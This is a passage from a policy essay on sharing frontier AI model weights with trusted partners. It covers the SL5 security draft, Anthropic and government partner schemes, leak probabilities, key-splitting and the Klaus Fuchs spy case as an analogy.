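A year after RAND's study, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) stated that no company yet met SL3. At that point, a partner could have matched a developer's security and still been vulnerable to criminals and insiders.

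### The SL5 standard and what developers promise

The most detailed attempt to describe the top level is *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026). They belong to a non-profit task force that consulted security staff from frontier laboratories, and they want laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. They assume an attacker equivalent to 1,000 skilled people working for years with up to $1 billion.

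Under the draft, the weights stay in "weight enclaves", each inside a single building. The enclaves belong to a larger network with no outside connections. Only tested and signed programs may run in an enclave, and nobody may write and run code there interactively. Two authorised people must be present in the secure areas at all times.

The draft also limits how fast data can leave an enclave, so that a thief who defeats every other defence still can't get the weights out quickly. If the limit were one megabit per second, the hypothetical 1,000-gigabyte model would take about 93 days to copy, compared with 22 hours on the connection in the earlier example. Quantising the weights from 8 bits to 4 would halve that to about 46 days, but the guards would still have weeks to notice.

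Staff fall into five tiers, and those closest to the weights face the most thorough checks. All staff fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US government clearances. The top tiers also have interviews, and the laboratory screens its most trusted staff again every 13 months. Thiergart and colleagues still doubt that a private company can vet people well enough to guard against states, because it has no access to government records and powers. They leave open whether laboratories will need the government's help.

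Applying these rules at ten partners would be very expensive, because each would need its own enclave, shielded rooms and vetted custodians. The draft also covers only development, training and internal use, so an outside partner couldn't reach an SL5 model over the internet. The partner's staff would probably have to go to one of the secure sites, or the developer would have to serve the model from a less protected system.

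Developers promise less in their own safety policies. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's levels and recommends higher ones for more dangerous abilities. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, its Responsible Scaling Policy promised protection against criminals and most employees. The policy excluded "sophisticated" insiders, meaning people who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights. Anthropic also had to document how models running on a partner's systems would meet the same requirements. The company has since revised the policy.

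The exclusion was candid, and it matters for sharing because a developer that doesn't claim it can stop its own trusted staff has little reason to expect a partner to stop theirs.

### Project Glasswing and the trusted partner list

Two schemes from 2026 superficially resemble trust networks because they admit only selected members. Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing, who could use Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in their software. By July it planned to add 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

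The US government's scheme began with *Executive Order 14409*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, by the law firm Taft, explains that the order calls for a voluntary framework. Developers may give the government access to a powerful model up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", and the two sides then choose those partners together. The order rules out using this process to create a compulsory licence. *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, adds that the government's access is subject to rules on confidentiality and insider risk.

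OpenAI soon used a version of this when it released GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June to about 20 partners that the US government had approved, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. The government cleared a broad release by 8 July.

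Later that month, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited unnamed sources who said the government would have to approve partners explicitly, including those in Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak. A White House official denied this and said that companies alone decided whom to admit and when. But in June the government had blocked access to two of Anthropic's models on national security grounds and restored it only after weeks of negotiation. After that, a developer may not feel free to ignore the government's advice about partners.

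Nobody outside a small circle could easily find out how to qualify. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the government had finalised its framework in August but had not published it. Sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it was unclear which partners would get early access and whether foreign governments could be among them. The framework also didn't clearly define a state-of-the-art model or a national security risk. The Information ran the headline *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*. In September a coalition of left- and right-wing groups called on the government to publish the framework, and Stan (2026) argued in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy favoured the large companies that had seen the rules.

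Friend-to-friend networks have no written criteria for membership either, but the person who vouches for a new member shares the risk. If Ben brings a spy into his WASTE group, the spy can read Ben's messages too. An official who approves the wrong company puts a developer's model at risk but personally loses much less.

| Arrangement | Who admits members | Who can remove them | What members hold |
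|---|---|---|---|
| Trust-only network | Existing members | Nobody | A usable copy |
| Cloud hosts and Los Alamos | The developer, by contract | The developer can stop sending new versions | Apparently a usable copy |
| Project Glasswing | Anthropic, reportedly with government approval | Anthropic, or the government through export controls | Use of the model |
| Trusted partner list | Developers and the government | Developers, by ending access | Use of the model |

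Partners in the last two schemes can use the model but don't receive its weights, so admitting the wrong partner is easier to correct. When a group used Mythos Preview without permission, for example, Anthropic could close its access and had no file to recover. A government that handed out weights under the same unclear criteria couldn't correct a mistake this way.

Axios' sources said that during the government's 30-day review, the models are kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them. So the framework relies on more than good faith, even for the government's own officials.

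### The case for trust

There is still a serious case for relying on trust when a developer has few partners. If each partner has a 1% chance of a leak per year, the yearly chance of at least one leak is about 3% with three partners and 9.6% with ten. A developer with three partners can also visit each of them, meet the people who handle the file and notice when they leave. A similarly small number of cloud companies host frontier models.

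A long relationship gives a partner a reason not to leak the weights. Suppose a host earns $20 million a year from serving a model and expects to do so for ten more years. If a fingerprint gives the developer an 80% chance of tracing a leak, the host would lose $160 million on average by leaking, before any lawsuit. Selling the weights would be worthwhile only if a buyer offered more than that.

An employee has much less to lose than the company. With the same 80% chance of being caught, someone who earns $300,000 a year and risks ten years' pay would lose $2.4 million on average. A buyer could therefore bribe the employee for a small fraction of what it would have to pay the company. Both sums are small compared with the $1 billion that Thiergart and colleagues allow for a state's operation. Repeated business keeps the organisation honest, but the organisation must then keep everyone who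 can access the file honest.

Criminal law helps here because it can punish individuals. In the United States, stealing a trade secret carries up to ten years in prison, or up to 15 if the theft benefits a foreign government. Contracts can add heavy damages, and OpenAI's GPT-2 agreement imposed unlimited liability. These threats probably work well on people with careers and families within the court's reach. They work poorly on a foreign intelligence officer, and hardly at all on someone who believes leaking the model is right.

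Sharing copies among several holders also protects against loss. If a developer went bankrupt, had a fire or was ordered to withdraw its model, its partners could keep using it. Suppose each holder has a 2% chance per year of losing its copy, independently of the others. The chance that everyone loses it is 2% with one holder, 0.04% with two and about eight in a million with three. Going from three holders to ten therefore adds very little safety but more than triples the chance of a leak.

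A government order can apply to every holder in the country at once, so one of the three copies might have to be abroad. That copy would survive because the government couldn't stop it, which is also why the government may object to it. The June restrictions on Anthropic's models suggest that this conflict would arise quickly.

The group can get most of the benefit of redundancy without trusting every member with a usable copy of the model, though. Each partner could store an encrypted copy of the weights and a share of the decryption key. If the developer failed, any three of ten partners could combine their shares to recover the key and restore the model. Until then, a thief who stole one partner's files couldn't decrypt the weights. Splitting the key is practical because it is only a few dozen bytes long, whereas splitting the weights themselves would take too much storage and communication.

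### How long the secret has to last

The best argument for relying on trust may be that the weights need protection for only a limited time. Once anyone can download an equally capable open-weight model, a leak of the older model does little further harm. The time this takes is roughly the lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones.

That lag can be short. On 17 July 2026, three weeks after GPT-5.6's restricted preview began, the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI unveiled its open-weight model Kimi K3. CNBC reported that K3 had largely caught up with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Fable, and had beaten the American models on at least one independent test. One release isn't enough to establish the usual lag, so the risk is worth calculating for several possible lags.

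With the illustrative 1% yearly risk per member, the leak formula gives these chances for ten partners:

| Time the secret must last | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.5% |
| 6 months | 4.9% |
| 12 months | 9.6% |

A 4.9% risk might be acceptable for a model whose early release would mainly cost the developer money. Mistral's calm response to the Miqu leak is consistent with this. The same risk would be much harder to accept for a model that could help people attack hospitals or power stations. The relevant lag would then be the lag in that skill, which may be longer than the lag on general tests.

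The table describes one version of a model, but partners usually want the next one too. A group that receives a new version every six months always has something worth stealing, and its chance of a leak over a year is still 9.6%. Ageing does reduce the damage from a leak. If open-weight models are six months behind and a leak is equally likely at any time, the newest version will on average have three months left before they catch up. A thief who takes it once gains those three months, while an intruder who stays and collects every version gains the full six each time.

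Glasswing exists so that companies can repair their software before attackers have a similar model, and a few months can be valuable for this. The earlier the model leaks, the more of that time they lose. A developer could therefore offer partners remote access at first and give them full copies only late in the model's period of secrecy. This would suit a hospital that wants to run the model on its own machines and can wait.

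The lag could change. If developers restrict their best models for longer, those models stay further ahead of the public ones, and the weights have to stay secret throughout the restriction and then the lag. Open-weight developers may also depend partly on distilling closed models, so better defences against distillation could slow them.

The fact that stolen models become outdated is least reassuring for AI that can do AI research, which worries Thiergart and colleagues most. They expect such AI to be worth more inside a laboratory than as a product, because it could help build its successor. A rival that stole it might use it to stay level with the developer or overtake it, and that advantage might last even after the stolen model was outdated.

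### Klaus Fuchs

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, tested trust between close allies with a secret of comparable importance. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist, fled to Britain in 1933. In 1941 he joined Britain's secret atomic research under Rudolf Peierls, who also gave him a room in his house. Later that year Fuchs began passing information to the Soviet Union.

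Britain's security service, MI5, had reports that Fuchs was a communist. It gave little weight to one from the German consulate in Bristol because the source was the Nazi government. The project needed good physicists, and his colleagues thought highly of him. When Britain sent scientists to join the American project in late 1943, General Leslie Groves, who ran it, accepted a British assurance that all of them had been cleared, and the United States did not do its own investigation of Fuchs.

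This was a short chain of vouching, in which the Americans relied on MI5's judgement of Fuchs. Their trust in MI5 may have been reasonable, but it could not correct MI5's mistake. Fuchs had already been spying for two years when the Americans admitted him, so the failure did not depend on anything that happened afterwards.

Fuchs worked at Los Alamos from August 1944. In June 1945, a month before the first test explosion, he gave a Soviet courier a description of the plutonium bomb. Nobody identified him as a spy until 1949, when American codebreakers found evidence against him in old Soviet messages. He confessed in January 1950 and received 14 years in prison, the longest sentence the law allowed. The Soviet Union had tested a close copy of the American bomb in August 1949. Many historians think the spying saved it a year or two.

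Fuchs met almost every condition that the case for trust relies on. He worked among people who knew him well, his career depended on their good opinion, and he faced prison if caught. None of this stopped him from spying, because he acted out of conviction. The power to expel him didn't help either, because his spying went undetected for eight years.

Direct American checks also let spies into Los Alamos. Theodore Hall, a young physicist, and David Greenglass, an army machinist, were Americans whom the United States had admitted itself, and both passed secrets to the Soviet Union. The Fuchs case therefore doesn't show that the Americans should simply have done their own vetting. It also can't be used to calculate a partner's p, because it is famous for the leak, and most of the thousands of people at Los Alamos kept the secret.

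After Fuchs's report, Soviet scientists still needed four more years to produce plutonium, build factories and make the design work. Someone who receives a usable copy of a model's weights needs only suitable hardware and could be running the model the same week. A single spy at one partner could therefore do damage much faster than Fuchs did.

However, Fuchs carried much of his secret in his head, where guards couldn't find it. RAND makes the same point about a model's architecture, the plan of how its parts fit together. An engineer can memorise that plan, but nobody can memorise the weights, which can run to a trillion numbers. A modern Fuchs would have to move a very large file, and a partner could stop that with a slow outbound connection, a second person in the room or hardware that never releases the weights. The partner would have to install those controls before it had any reason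 to suspect him.
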